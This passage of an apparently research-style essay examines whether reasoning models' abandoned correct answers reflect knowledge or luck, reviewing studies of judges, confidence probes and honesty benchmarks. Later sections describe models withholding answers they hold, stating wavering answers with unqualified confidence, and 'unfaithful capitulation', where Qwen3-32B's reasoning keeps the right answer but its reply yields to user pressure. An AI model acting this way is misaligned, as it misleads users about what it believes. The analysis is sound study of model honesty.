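Part of the reason is that the judge accepts far more of the newer models' correct solutions (94.8%, against 61.6% for the older ones). The other part is that a question keeps its credit if the judge accepts just one correct solution, and the newer models often produce dozens. Even if a judge had an independent 38% chance of rejecting each correct solution, it would reject all of ten only about once in 16,000 cases. A researcher studying abandoned answers has one trace at a time, and so needs the judge's verdict on each derivation, not CoT-Pass@k.

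Giving the judge the answer key makes its verdicts harder to interpret. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had seven models look for errors in physics solutions with wrong answers. When the prompt labeled a solution's wrong answer as correct, the models flagged errors 66 percentage points less often than when it gave the true answer, and 39 points less often than when it gave no answer.

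Because every abandoned correct answer matches the key, a judge with the key would probably be too lenient about the reasoning behind it. It would be safer to withhold the key and mix in wrong candidates from the same traces. If the judge accepts the arguments for the wrong candidates just as often, its approval is weak evidence that the correct answers were derived.

A stronger judge may do better. Yeadon and colleagues tested how well eight models detect errors without an answer key. The models' balanced accuracy averaged 64%, where guessing gives 50%, but the best, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 84%. The audit of CoT-Pass@k didn't include a model of that class.

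### How often correct answers rest on invalid reasoning

On artificial problems, a program can check every step, so no judge model is needed. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with 124 million parameters on valid solutions to synthetic arithmetic word problems. Each problem defines a set of linked quantities, so the program can verify that a step uses the right ones. On the longest problems in training, with 15 operations, 0.5% of the model's correct answers had invalid traces. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, both longer than any problem in training.

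Luck accounts for some of these answers. All arithmetic in these problems wraps around at 23, so there are only 23 possible answers, and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. But on problems with 23 operations, the model got the right answer at least 30% of the time when its trace was invalid. Many of those traces must have been partly right.

The check also rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity, even if that quantity has the same value as the right one. Of the 750 invalid traces that ended in correct answers at 23 operations, 377 failed because a step used the wrong inputs, 352 because the program could not parse them, and none because of an arithmetic error.

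Yeadon and colleagues found much less unsupported reasoning in far stronger models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted 79 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very hard questions. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions, and the lead author resolved disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained an error.

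The model lacked a valid argument for its answer in only two of those 24 cases. In the others, the error was in a line of thought that the model dropped or repaired, in a side remark, or in a calculation that didn't affect the answer. In one of the two lucky cases, the question was whether a resonance frequency goes up or down when a player fits a mute to a violin. The model correctly answered "down", but its argument was about the amplitude. In the other, the model had to count the values below 14. It claimed that two of them were identical, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. The count was still right because both are below 14.

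Two of 154 is 1.3%, and even allowing for the small sample, the underlying rate is probably below 5%. Much of the contrast with 31.6% comes from how invalid is defined. Puduppully and colleagues reject a trace for any bad step, whereas Yeadon and colleagues count only the two solutions whose answers have no valid support. If any error counts, the physics figure is 24 of 154, or 16%.

The choice of definition matters even more in long traces. Lee and colleagues found in *ReasoningFlow* that 79.6% of wrong steps in the reasoning models they examined had no connection to the final answer, and another 6.0% contributed to a correct one. A check of whether an abandoned answer of 12 was derived should therefore look only at the steps that lead to 12.

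Neither study measured abandoned answers, so the rates they found may not apply to those. A model may be more likely to abandon an answer it had little support for, in which case bare guesses would be more common among abandoned answers than among final ones. Yeadon and colleagues also left out multiple-choice and factual-recall questions, partly to reduce guessing.

### Correct answers from shortened reasoning

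Nguyen and colleagues' study of early stopping comes closer, because it scores the reasoning up to the point where a model stopped. They applied four stopping methods to four open models and gave each shortened trace and its answer to a judge model, DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, which scored from 10 to 100 how well the reasoning supported the answer. With full reasoning, correct answers averaged between 67 and 96, depending on the model and benchmark.

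Stopping early usually lowered the score even when the answer was right. For three of the methods, the loss was mostly 4 to 17 points on programming problems and 5 to 13 on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, it was 10 to 32 points.

The fourth method, TERMINATOR, sometimes did far worse. With Qwen3.5-4B on TruthfulQA, its correct answers scored about 18 on average, 73 points lower than those from full reasoning. The model gave these answers with almost no written support. It may have recalled them, or guessed them from the list of options that TruthfulQA offers. Most counts of abandoned answers depend on forced answers, which could include many cases like these.

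The judge's high scores are less informative. With full reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B's wrong answers on TruthfulQA averaged 80.5, not far below the 93.7 average for its correct answers. The judge also had reference information about the questions, which could have inflated its scores for correct answers, as it did in the physics experiment.

### If the written steps are not the real computation

A derivation check assumes that the steps a model writes produced its answer, but they may not have. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on problems paired with solutions to other problems, so it learned to write irrelevant working. It still answered 82% of problems within its training range correctly, though its written solutions did not record how it reached those answers.

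Lee and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a large reasoning model. Another team had developed a way to measure how much one step influences a later one, by hiding the earlier step from the model and recording how its predictions for the later step change. These measurements predicted the logical links between steps little better than assuming that each step depends on the steps just before it.

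The objection has less force on long problems. At 15 operations, the model that Puduppully and colleagues trained on valid solutions got 99% right, while the one trained on irrelevant working got 20% and the one trained to answer with no working got 25%. When a problem is too long to solve without writing anything down, the written steps evidently help produce the answer, even if they don't faithfully record all of the computation.

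The argument against luck doesn't need a faithful record either. Anyone can check the halving argument for BALL, and it proves 12 whatever happened inside the model. The model may have recalled 12 first and written the argument to fit, as it may have done with the octagon. But a sound argument can't lead to a wrong answer, so a model that only invents justifications for its guesses will seldom produce a sound argument.

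The model might still recite a textbook argument it doesn't understand. A researcher could test this by asking about LULL, which has three identical Ls, so 24 must be divided by 6 instead of 2. If the model answers 12 again, it has learned a phrase about repeated letters but not the reason for it.

Even a sound derivation doesn't show that the model favoured its conclusion. The BALL trace meets the justification standard for knowledge, but the model still favoured a bad objection over its own proof.

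A missing derivation shows much less, especially for facts. The question of which company makes the Volvo B58, for example, has no steps to write out. A model that knows the answer and a model that guesses it may both write just "Volvo", and a derivation check can't distinguish them. A missing derivation doesn't rule out calculation either, since the model trained to answer with no working got 88% of the problems right within its training range. For a bare "Volvo", the evidence has to come from how often the model gives that answer on fresh attempts, or from how much more probability it gives to "Volvo" than to "BMW" when it answers.

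## What the model's confidence at that point shows

When a trace gives 12 with no argument, a researcher can still measure how confident the model was in 12 at that point. A model guessing among five answers should give each a probability of about 0.2, so a confidence of 0.9 in 12 looks like evidence against luck. The strength of that evidence depends on how the researcher measures confidence and on how confident the model was in the wrong answers it tried.

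### Five ways to measure confidence

Confidence is usually measured as the probability of the answer a model gives when forced to stop reasoning. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop*, cut traces just before each "Wait", added a phrase such as "The final answer is", and let the model write its most probable answer. They scored that answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If the model writes 12 as two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36, but the geometric mean is 0.6. DEER, a stopping method described in *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), uses the ordinary mean, which gives 0.65. A reported confidence of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

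Hosseini and colleagues caution that a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the answer is right 80% of the time. In 480 traces from Nemotron, an 8-billion-parameter model, on AIME 2024, they found that forced answers with higher confidence were more often correct. But confidence was even more closely related to whether the forced answer matched the model's final answer. The score seems to track how settled the model's answer is at least as much as whether it is correct.

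A researcher can also force many answers at the same point and see how often they agree. If 115 of 128 forced answers to the BALL question are 12, the agreement is about 90%. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, forced 128 answers after each line of their traces to measure how often the model would be correct there. The agreement rate is easier to interpret than a mean of token probabilities, but collecting their answers and traces took more than 20,000 hours of GPU time.

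Wang and colleagues proposed a signal that takes less compute. It is based on entropy, which measures how spread out a prediction is. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability. With natural logarithms, it is 0.33 for a 90:10 split between two outcomes and 0.69 for an even split. Their method adds the marker that ends the reasoning and computes the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, which takes about as much compute as generating one token. Stopping the reasoning when this entropy settled saved 12% to 22% of the tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without lowering accuracy.

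The method also worked when a different model computed the entropy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model monitored a 70-billion-parameter one, and a 4-billion-parameter model monitored Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The smaller model's only input was the larger one's text, so in those cases the entropy must reflect how finished the text looks, not information in the larger model that was missing from its text.

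The model can also rate its own answer. One method, called P(True), shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and takes the probability of the reply "True". Gekhman and colleagues found that on factual questions P(True) ranked answers better than the probability of generating them, in every setting they tested. Asking the model for a numerical score worked poorly in their early trials. Hosseini and colleagues trained models to give such a score, but the target was the model's own probability for its forced answer, so the models learned to report how firmly they held an answer rather than whether it was correct. The training shortened their output by 10% to 19% on average, at about the same accuracy.

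For the remaining measure, a researcher trains a classifier to predict whether an answer is correct, using the model's internal activations instead of its output. Unlike the other measures, this one is trained with an answer key, so it can detect information that the model has but never uses.

### The Gemma study

*Sometimes a reasoning model appears to pass through the correct answer*, the LessWrong post that proposed the "fragile correctness" hypothesis, uses the model's confidence to argue against luck. It describes a test of Gemma 4 12B on 1,198 multiple-choice questions, which cut each trace at several points and recorded the model's forced answer and its probability. The model lost a correct answer on 179 questions (14.9%), made up of 122 of the 1,000 from MMLU-Pro (12.2%) and 57 of the 198 from GPQA-Diamond (28.8%).

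The author then ran those questions again from the beginning. On both benchmarks, the model lost the correct answer again in 46.8% of cases, far more often than on questions it had originally answered correctly or got wrong throughout. In about a quarter of the cases (25.2% and 24%, apparently one figure per benchmark), it lost the answer again after giving the correct option a probability above 0.9. The author concludes that these cases are less likely to be random guesses.

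On its own, the 46.8% is what guessing would produce. Under the chance baseline, a model that picks at random among four options each time it changes its answer loses a correct answer on 43% of attempts if it makes four guesses and on 51% if it makes five. The two comparison groups don't rule out guessing. A model would seldom lose answers on questions it knows, or on questions where it is fixed on a wrong option, so the losses would recur on the questions where it guesses. The post's author accepts that the repeated losses could reflect hard questions.

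The probability above 0.9 is better evidence of knowledge, because a model guessing evenly among four options would give each 0.25. But a model can guess an option, write a paragraph in its favour and then be nearly certain to repeat it when stopped. Its confidence would then come from the paragraph, and it would be as confident in a wrong option after writing a similar paragraph for it. The post reports no such figure for wrong options.

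A commenter asked whether the author had rerun the whole question or only continued from the point where the answer was correct, and suggested that a full rerun might reveal more about the question's difficulty than about the model's state at that point. The commenter proposed keeping the trace up to the correct answer, removing the phrase that forces an answer, and sampling several continuations. If most of them ended on a wrong answer, the model's correct answer was fragile.

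The author confirmed that the reruns had started from scratch and liked the idea, but doubted that it would add much. On a hard question, the model might guess the correct option and most continuations would then end on a different answer, which would look just like fragile correctness.

The author is right about a low retention rate, which has several explanations, but a high one would have been more informative. If most continuations kept the correct option, the original switch away from it was probably a slip. Continuing from the prefix would also separate how often the model reaches the correct option from how often it then leaves it, which a full rerun mixes together.

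The author also tried to detect losses in time to prevent them. The training data came from 150 questions, 75 from each benchmark, divided equally between answer losses, correct final answers and stable wrong answers. Ten runs of each question, cut at nine points from 10% to 90% of the trace, gave 13,500 examples. The author used these to train linear classifiers at every fourth layer of the model to predict whether the current answer was correct, whether it would change, whether it would change to a wrong answer, and whether a correct answer would be lost.

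The classifier for any change was the most accurate, but stopping the model when that classifier predicted a change helped least. The classifier for losses helped most, raising accuracy by at most 5.2% on the questions with answer losses and by 8.3% on a narrower subset of them that the post calls normalised losses. Questions with answer losses are a minority, so if the 5.2% means percentage points, the gain over all 1,198 questions is about 0.8 points. This assumes that stopping early never lowered accuracy on the others.

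Only 1,085 of the 13,500 examples (8%) were losses, and the author notes that in most of them the model had given the correct answer with low confidence. The author treats these low-confidence losses as noise that makes training harder. They also matter to whether the model knew the answer, because a lucky guess or a weak preference would also show up as a low probability on the correct option. The losses worth explaining are the minority in which the model had high confidence.

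### Classifiers for candidate answers

The best-known evidence that models encode whether their answers are correct comes from *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. Zhang and colleagues split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted any candidate answer from each chunk and compared it with the answer key. The researchers merged chunks without a candidate into the nearest chunk that had one. A small neural-network classifier received the model's last-layer activations at the final token of each chunk and predicted whether the candidate was correct. In many cases a linear classifier did as well as a larger one.

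They did this for six open reasoning models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), MATH, AIME and a set of logic puzzles. Accuracy is a poor measure here because most candidates are correct. On school arithmetic, the classifier for QwQ-32B was right 83% of the time and accepted 99% of the correct candidates, but must have accepted most of the wrong ones too. The AUC is a better measure. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was mostly above 0.7, and exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME.

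The scores were also well calibrated, so roughly 80% of candidates with a score of about 0.8 were correct. The average gap between the score and the share that were correct ranged from 0.01 to 0.14, depending on the model and benchmark.

A classifier trained on one benchmark worked less reliably on others. The table shows the AUC for the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill-Llama.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on logic puzzles |
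|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The classifiers transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but those trained on mathematics did little better than chance on the logic puzzles. On AIME, the average gap between the score and the actual share of correct answers grew to between 0.25 and 0.31, so a score of 0.9 there can't be read as a 90% chance that the answer is correct. The AIME test used only 30 problems, so the differences in that column are uncertain.

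Zhang and colleagues then stopped the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH as soon as the classifier's score for a candidate answer passed a threshold. At 0.85, the model used about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 88.2%, against 88.6% without stopping. At 0.9, it used 19% fewer tokens and accuracy did not change. Much of the later reasoning was therefore unnecessary. The result doesn't show that the classifier can recover abandoned correct answers, since stopping never raised accuracy above 88.6%. However, there may have been few such answers to recover on a benchmark this easy.

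The larger problem is that the AUC compares candidates from different questions. For example, an easy question might have five correct candidates, and a hard one might have one correct candidate and four wrong ones. A classifier that detects only how hard the question is would give all five candidates for the easy question a high score and all five for the hard question the same low score. Its AUC would be 0.92, counting ties as half, even though it can't tell the correct candidate for the hard question from the wrong ones, which is the distinction that matters for an abandoned answer.

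Some of the information comes from the question. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They compared classifiers that used a model's own activations with classifiers that used those of another model reading the same question. The second group could succeed just because both models fail on the same questions, so they tested on questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. A model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. These classifiers saw no candidate answers, so the result doesn't refute Zhang and colleagues, but it does mean that predicting correctness in mathematics may not require information found only in the model's own activations.

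The text of a trace also helps predict whether its final answer will be correct. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested this kind of prediction on traces from two Qwen3 models. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a classifier trained on activations reached an AUC of 0.81, and one that used only eleven features of the text, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.77.

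The classifier was well calibrated overall, yet at the final step it gave a score of at least 0.5 to 81% of the wrong traces where the model could have succeeded until one step ruined its chances. It did the same for 47% of the wrong traces where the model could still have reached a correct answer at every step. A classifier can make such errors and still be well calibrated because wrong traces are a minority.

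### Ranking the correct answer above its rivals

Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in question difficulty. *Inside-Out* therefore defines knowledge as the share of answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than a plausible wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model may identify an answer as wrong without knowing the right one, so judging answers one at a time is not enough.

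They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer, or a recording's label. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and scored every answer with both external and internal methods. *External* scores use only the model's output probabilities, including P(True). The *internal* score comes from a linear classifier on the activations, trained mostly on facts that the model probably knew. They say a model has *hidden knowledge* if the internal score ranks answers better than the external scores do.

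The internal score beat the best external score for all three models on all four subjects, by a relative 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but 14% for Llama 3 8B. The Volvo B58 example had two correct answers and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the classifier ranked all eight.

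The classifier still gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 chance of being correct. It gave "Volvo" 0.080, just above the 0.065 for "BMW Group". An observer looking for answers above 0.9 would have missed both Volvo answers. Knowledge in the ranking sense therefore doesn't require high confidence, and an abandoned answer of 12 that scored 0.4 could qualify if every competing answer scored lower.

On 9% of questions, the classifier's top-ranked answer was correct but the model never generated it. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave that answer a probability below 1%. A trace would be unlikely to contain such an answer, so counts of abandoned correct answers don't include these cases.

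The more common failure is closer to the one at issue here. Averaged over the three models, the samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, but the answer that the classifier scored highest was correct for only 23.7%. The most probable answer, chosen without sampling, was correct for 21.2%. Using the classifier helped a little, but although it was trained to pick out correct answers, it failed to do so for nearly half of the questions where the model had produced one. Many of the correct answers it missed could have been lucky guesses.

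The classifier also learned from labelled examples, and the definition of knowledge partly determines whether information that only a trained classifier can extract should count. If the stated test is the classifier's ranking, the information counts as latent knowledge.

### Probability moving between rival answers

A single confidence score doesn't show how the remaining probability is spread over other answers. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 continuations from the trace after every 16 tokens and recorded the final answers, which gave a distribution of answers at each point. In their illustration, 12 is the most common answer at first, but its share falls until 18 overtakes it, as in the invented BALL trace.

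Entropy would not show this change. It is the same when 12 has 90% of the probability and 18 has 10% as when the shares are reversed. A trace can therefore start with high probability on the correct answer and end with equally high probability on the wrong one, without a difference in entropy between the two points. The researchers found that pairs of traces with similar entropy throughout often differed in which answer was most probable, using traces from sixteen open models on four benchmarks.

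They divide traces that end wrong into four types, according to whether the correct answer was ever the most probable ending:

| Type of failure | At the start | During the trace | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never discovered | Not leading | Never leads | Not leading |
| Escape | Leading | May lose and regain the lead | Not leading |
| Failed rescue | Not leading | Takes the lead at some point | Not leading |
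| Stochastic miss | Leading or not | May lead or not | Leading, but the model happens to give another answer |

An abandoned 12 could fall into any of these categories. If 12 appears in the trace but the correct answer was never discovered in this sense, 12 was never the likeliest ending, and chance is a good explanation for its appearance. In an escape, the model favoured 12 before writing anything, so it didn't find the answer by searching. A stochastic miss is close to a slip of the tongue, since most continuations would have ended on 12.

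A failed rescue is harder to interpret. The model may have worked out 12 and then rejected it after more reasoning, or it may have written 12 by luck and briefly favoured its own guess. With only 16 continuations per point, the leading answer can also change by chance. If 12 and 18 are equally probable, one will often lead nine to seven, and a tie counts as a lead for the correct answer.

These distributions describe the answer the model would reach if it continued, which can differ greatly from the answer it would give if stopped. Zhou and colleagues found that a misleading hint changed most forced answers but hardly any final ones. A study of abandoned answers would ideally measure both, but this takes a lot of computation. A trace of 600 tokens, the limit in these experiments, needs 624 continuations, and a trace of 20,000 tokens would need about 20,000.

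### Confidence in abandoned wrong answers

With any of these measures, a researcher has to compare the model's confidence in the correct answers it abandoned with its confidence in the wrong answers it abandoned before treating high confidence as a sign of knowledge.

Suppose the model attempts the BALL question and first divides 24 by 3, the number of different letters, which gives 8. It rejects 8, tries and rejects 12, and ends on 18. A researcher cuts the trace right after each candidate and forces an answer. The table shows how two hypothetical models might answer.

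| Candidate | Confidence, first model | Confidence, second model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (wrong, abandoned) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 12 (correct, abandoned) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both models have a confidence of 0.9 in the correct answer, 12, so a study that measures only that can't distinguish them. The first model was just as confident in 8, so its confidence isn't evidence that it recognised 12 as correct. It may be confident in whatever it has just written. It fails the ranking definition because 12 doesn't score higher than 8. The second model passes this comparison because it was more confident in 12 than in 8, even though it later abandoned 12.

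The same logic applies to a whole set of traces. Suppose a model's failures contain 100 abandoned correct answers and 300 abandoned wrong ones. If half of each group had a confidence above 0.9, the high-confidence answers would be 50 correct and 150 wrong. A quarter of them would be correct, the same share as among all the abandoned answers. If half of the correct answers but only a tenth of the wrong ones had a confidence above 0.9, there would be 50 correct and 30 wrong, and 62.5% of the high-confidence answers would be correct.

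Several findings suggest that a model can be highly confident in a wrong answer. In the experiment with the misleading hint, most forced answers repeated the wrong answer that the researchers had just inserted. Nguyen and colleagues found that most of the stopping methods they audited failed mainly by ending the reasoning before the model had reached a reliable answer. Some of these methods rely on confidence, so wrong answers probably trigger them too.

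*SanSi* (2026) gives a direct comparison, though from a model that chooses an answer by passing the question through the same layers several times. Wrong answers that stayed the same throughout ended with an average confidence of 0.782, compared with 0.763 for correct answers that replaced an earlier wrong one. Those wrong answers were final, not abandoned, but the figures show that a model can be slightly more confident in a wrong answer than in a correct one it reached by revision.

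Brief peaks of confidence are also to be expected in failed traces. In the example traces in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), confidence rose early and stayed high when the final answer was correct, but kept fluctuating when it was wrong. Every abandoned correct answer comes from a trace that ended wrong, so a single value above 0.9 could be one of many peaks, some of them at wrong answers. Mid-trace confidence may also be less informative in general, since *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that the patterns separating correct from incorrect traces are concentrated near the end.

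A fair comparison has to use wrong candidates from the same question, because models tend to be more confident on easy questions. It should leave out the wrong final answer, which usually has more text supporting it than any abandoned candidate. It should also measure confidence the same way for correct and wrong candidates, so a study that takes the correct answer's highest confidence across nine points must do the same for the wrong ones.

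The data from the Gemma study may be enough for this. When the model abandons the correct option on a GPQA question, two wrong options remain besides the one it finally chose. The author could count how often the model's confidence in each of these rose above 0.9 before the model dropped it. If each did so about as often as the correct option, the correct answers that the model abandoned after high confidence would look like guesses it had briefly argued itself into. If they rarely did, the model was favouring the correct option for some reason other than having just written it down.

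Some evidence suggests that the comparison could favour knowledge over chance. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer, predict correctness better than simple signals such as length and token probability. After adjustment for question difficulty, the activations added little when comparing answers to different questions, but they still helped to tell a correct answer from a wrong one to the same question.

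## Which claims about honesty survive these tests

Whether a model's final answer is dishonest depends on what the model favoured when it gave that answer. All four tests measure what it favoured when the correct answer appeared, which may be thousands of tokens earlier. So even if a fair comparison of confidence showed that a model favoured 12 over 8 and 18 when it wrote 12, that would not make its final answer of 18 dishonest.

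### Honesty and accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguish accuracy from honesty, which many evaluations had mixed together. A model is accurate if its beliefs are true and honest if its statements agree with its beliefs, so it can be honest and still wrong about nearly everything. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is intended to be accepted as true.

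This definition requires a way to determine what a model believes. Ren and colleagues take a model's belief to be the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it to mislead, provided it also answers related questions consistently. For each of 1,500 examples, they wrote a prompt that gives the model a reason to state something false, such as a request for a press statement, and neutral prompts about the same fact. They ask the neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. A judge model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, Ren and colleagues record that the model has no belief and don't count anything it states under pressure as a lie.

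In the invented BALL trace, the model writes 12, accepts a bad objection and ends on 18. By then 18 is its view, and it reports that view. If someone adds up a bill correctly, doubts the total, recounts badly and announces the second figure, they have made a mistake but have not lied.

The model that ends on 12 in 40 of 100 attempts and on 18 in another 35 is harder to classify, because it may have no belief to report. Its three neutral answers would all be 12 in 6.4% of cases and all be 18 in 4.3%. If consistency means that all three must match, Ren and colleagues would record no belief in the remaining 89% or so.

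Ren and colleagues' scoring rule can't be applied directly to abandoned answers, though. In the 6.4% of cases where the model happened to answer 12 three times, a later 18 would differ from its recorded belief and look like a lie. Ren and colleagues can treat such a mismatch as a lie because they wrote a motive to lie into their scenarios, so they did not need to check for intent separately. A question about the letters of BALL gives the model no such motive, so the same mismatch would only reflect its inconsistency.

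### Four readings of an abandoned correct answer

The dispute between knowledge and chance contains at least four different claims about what happened when a model wrote 12 and answered 18:

- **Failed selection:** the model guessed several answers, one of them was right, and it had no good way to pick that one.
- **Unstable lean:** the model favoured 12, perhaps even with a proof, but further reasoning moved it to 18.
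- **Withheld knowledge:** the model still held 12 at the end and gave 18 anyway.
- **Hidden wavering:** the model was unsure between answers, and its reply stated 18 as though it had never considered anything else.

Only withheld knowledge counts as a lie under Ren and colleagues' definition. The table shows what each reading predicts for the four tests.

| Reading | Chance baseline | Retention rate | Derivation | Confidence in the correct answer |
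|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed selection | Traces contain the correct answer about as often as guessing would | About the success rate of fresh attempts | Missing, or no better than the arguments for wrong candidates | No higher than for abandoned wrong answers |
| Unstable lean | Somewhat more often than guessing would | Middling, with the correct answer the most common ending | Partial, or complete but followed by a bad objection | Somewhat higher than for abandoned wrong answers |
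| Withheld knowledge | Much more often than guessing would | High with a neutral prompt, lower if the prompt rewards a wrong answer | Complete, and never refuted in the trace | High, and still high at the end of the trace |
| Hidden wavering | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

The results so far fit a mixture of failed selection and unstable lean. Guessing could explain most of Qwen3's correct candidates on GPQA but probably not on AIME. When Zhou and colleagues resampled twelve failing points, the model usually kept the answer at some and nearly always lost it at others. The derivation checks scored final answers, and the Gemma study gave no confidence figures for wrong options, so neither adds much here.

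None of this favours withheld knowledge over an ordinary slip. If a model keeps 12 in 95% of continuations but one trace ends on 18, it may have slipped in that trace or deliberately hidden 12, and the 95% would be the same either way. Telling a lie from a slip requires evidence from the end of the trace and some evidence of a motive.

### Why hidden wavering does not depend on luck

Suppose a model's answer changes in its trace from 12 to 18, back to 12 and then to 18 again, and the model replies that the answer is 18, with no qualification. A user who sees only the reply can't tell that the model ever doubted it. The reply is misleading however the model arrived at 12. The user would want to know if the model had a proof of 12, and would also want to know if 12 was a lucky guess, because 18 was then probably a guess as well.

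This argument doesn't depend on which answers are correct. The reply is equally misleading when the trace wavers between 8 and 18, both wrong, and when it wavers but happens to end on 12, the correct answer. Abandoned correct answers are therefore a poor sample for studying the problem, since they leave out every wavering trace that ended on the right answer.

A model doesn't need to report every change of mind. If it writes 12, miscounts the letters, notices the mistake and returns to 12, the user loses nothing by not hearing about it. The honesty complaint applies only if the model is still unsettled when it replies. Forcing an answer at the end of a trace measures this badly, because a model tends to repeat the last answer it wrote. Having the model answer the question again from the start, many times, is a better guide. If only 35 in 100 of these attempts end on 18, an unqualified 18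 overstates how firmly the model holds that answer.

A model doesn't see how its other attempts would end. If it reasons smoothly to 18 and would have reasoned just as smoothly to 12 on another day, there is a fair case that it isn't hiding anything. That defence doesn't cover a model whose own trace goes back and forth, because the trace is part of its input when it writes the reply.

Ren and colleagues would not call such a reply a lie, because they score only explicit falsehoods, not omissions. The distinction between belief and commitment in *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) fits it better. Asad and colleagues ask a model how likely its answer is to be correct, and separately how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged. The model rates both from 0 to 1, and the difference is the belief–commitment gap. If the BALL model reported a belief of 0.45 that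 18 is correct and a commitment of 0.85, the gap would be 0.40. They note that these self-reports don't directly establish what the model holds internally.

The gap matters because people respond to commitment. When Asad and colleagues showed annotators pairs of deceptive answers, the annotators said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in 78% of comparisons. A confident answer of 18 from an unsettled model could have a similar effect, although the annotators were not reading honest mistakes. Answering "probably 18, possibly 12" would be no less accurate and would give the user a reason to check.

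It is an open question how often reasoning models waver without showing it in their final replies. The teams that counted abandoned answers appear not to have scored how certain those replies sounded, though they could easily add this to their data.

### When the trace still ends on the right answer

In the BALL trace, the reasoning and the reply agree on 18. Sometimes, though, the reasoning ends on the correct answer and the reply gives a wrong one. A judge model that only looks for a correct candidate in failed traces would count both cases as abandoned correct answers, even though the reasoning in the second case never abandons the correct answer. Cases of the second kind look much more like withheld knowledge.

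Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, put models under social pressure. They asked a question, recorded the answer, and then challenged it eight times in a row, restating the question each time. The challenges expressed doubt, dismissed the answer, suggested a wrong one, or appealed to emotion, experts or consensus. Their order varied between questions, and none included new evidence. After each challenge, the researchers recorded whether the reasoning trace ended on the correct answer and whether the reply gave it, which produces four possible states.

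| | Reply correct | Reply wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace ends on the correct answer** | The model holds its position | The model gives way only in its reply |
| **Trace ends on a wrong answer** | The reply is right despite the reasoning | The model gives way in both |

Li and colleagues call the top-right state "unfaithful capitulation". In one case, Qwen3-32B correctly answered that tonsillar tissue lies between two folds at the back of the mouth. When the user asked whether it was sure, the model went through the options again in its trace and settled on the same answer, but then replied that the tissue is found at all three listed sites.

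Their main measure is how often, when the model first got a question right and later got it wrong, its first wrong reply followed a trace ending on the correct answer. For Qwen3-32B, the share was 50.7% on a set of general-knowledge questions, 55.1% on the same set without answer options, and 50.0% on MMLU-Pro. It was 32% (8 of 25 cases) on school arithmetic, perhaps because the last line of a calculation is already the answer. With the model's thinking mode switched off, the share fell to between 11% and 15%.

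Li and colleagues conclude that the separate reasoning stage causes the mismatch. Their comparison supports this less firmly than it appears to, because the share of mismatches is calculated only from questions where the model gave way, and it gave way more often with thinking off. Suppose that without thinking a model gives way on 40 questions, and in 5 of them (12.5%) its reasoning still ends on the correct answer. With thinking on, it gives way on only 10, including the same 5 (50%). The share has quadrupled, but thinking has produced no new mismatches. It has only prevented 30 cases in which the reasoning and the reply would both have been wrong. Counting mismatches per question asked would show how much of the difference arises this way.

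Results for two other models fit Li and colleagues' account, but each figure comes from only 9 to 21 lost questions. GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons in a separate stage, reached 52.9% on MMLU-Pro. Gemma 4 31B, with its thinking mode off and instructions to reason within its reply, reached 19% to 22%.

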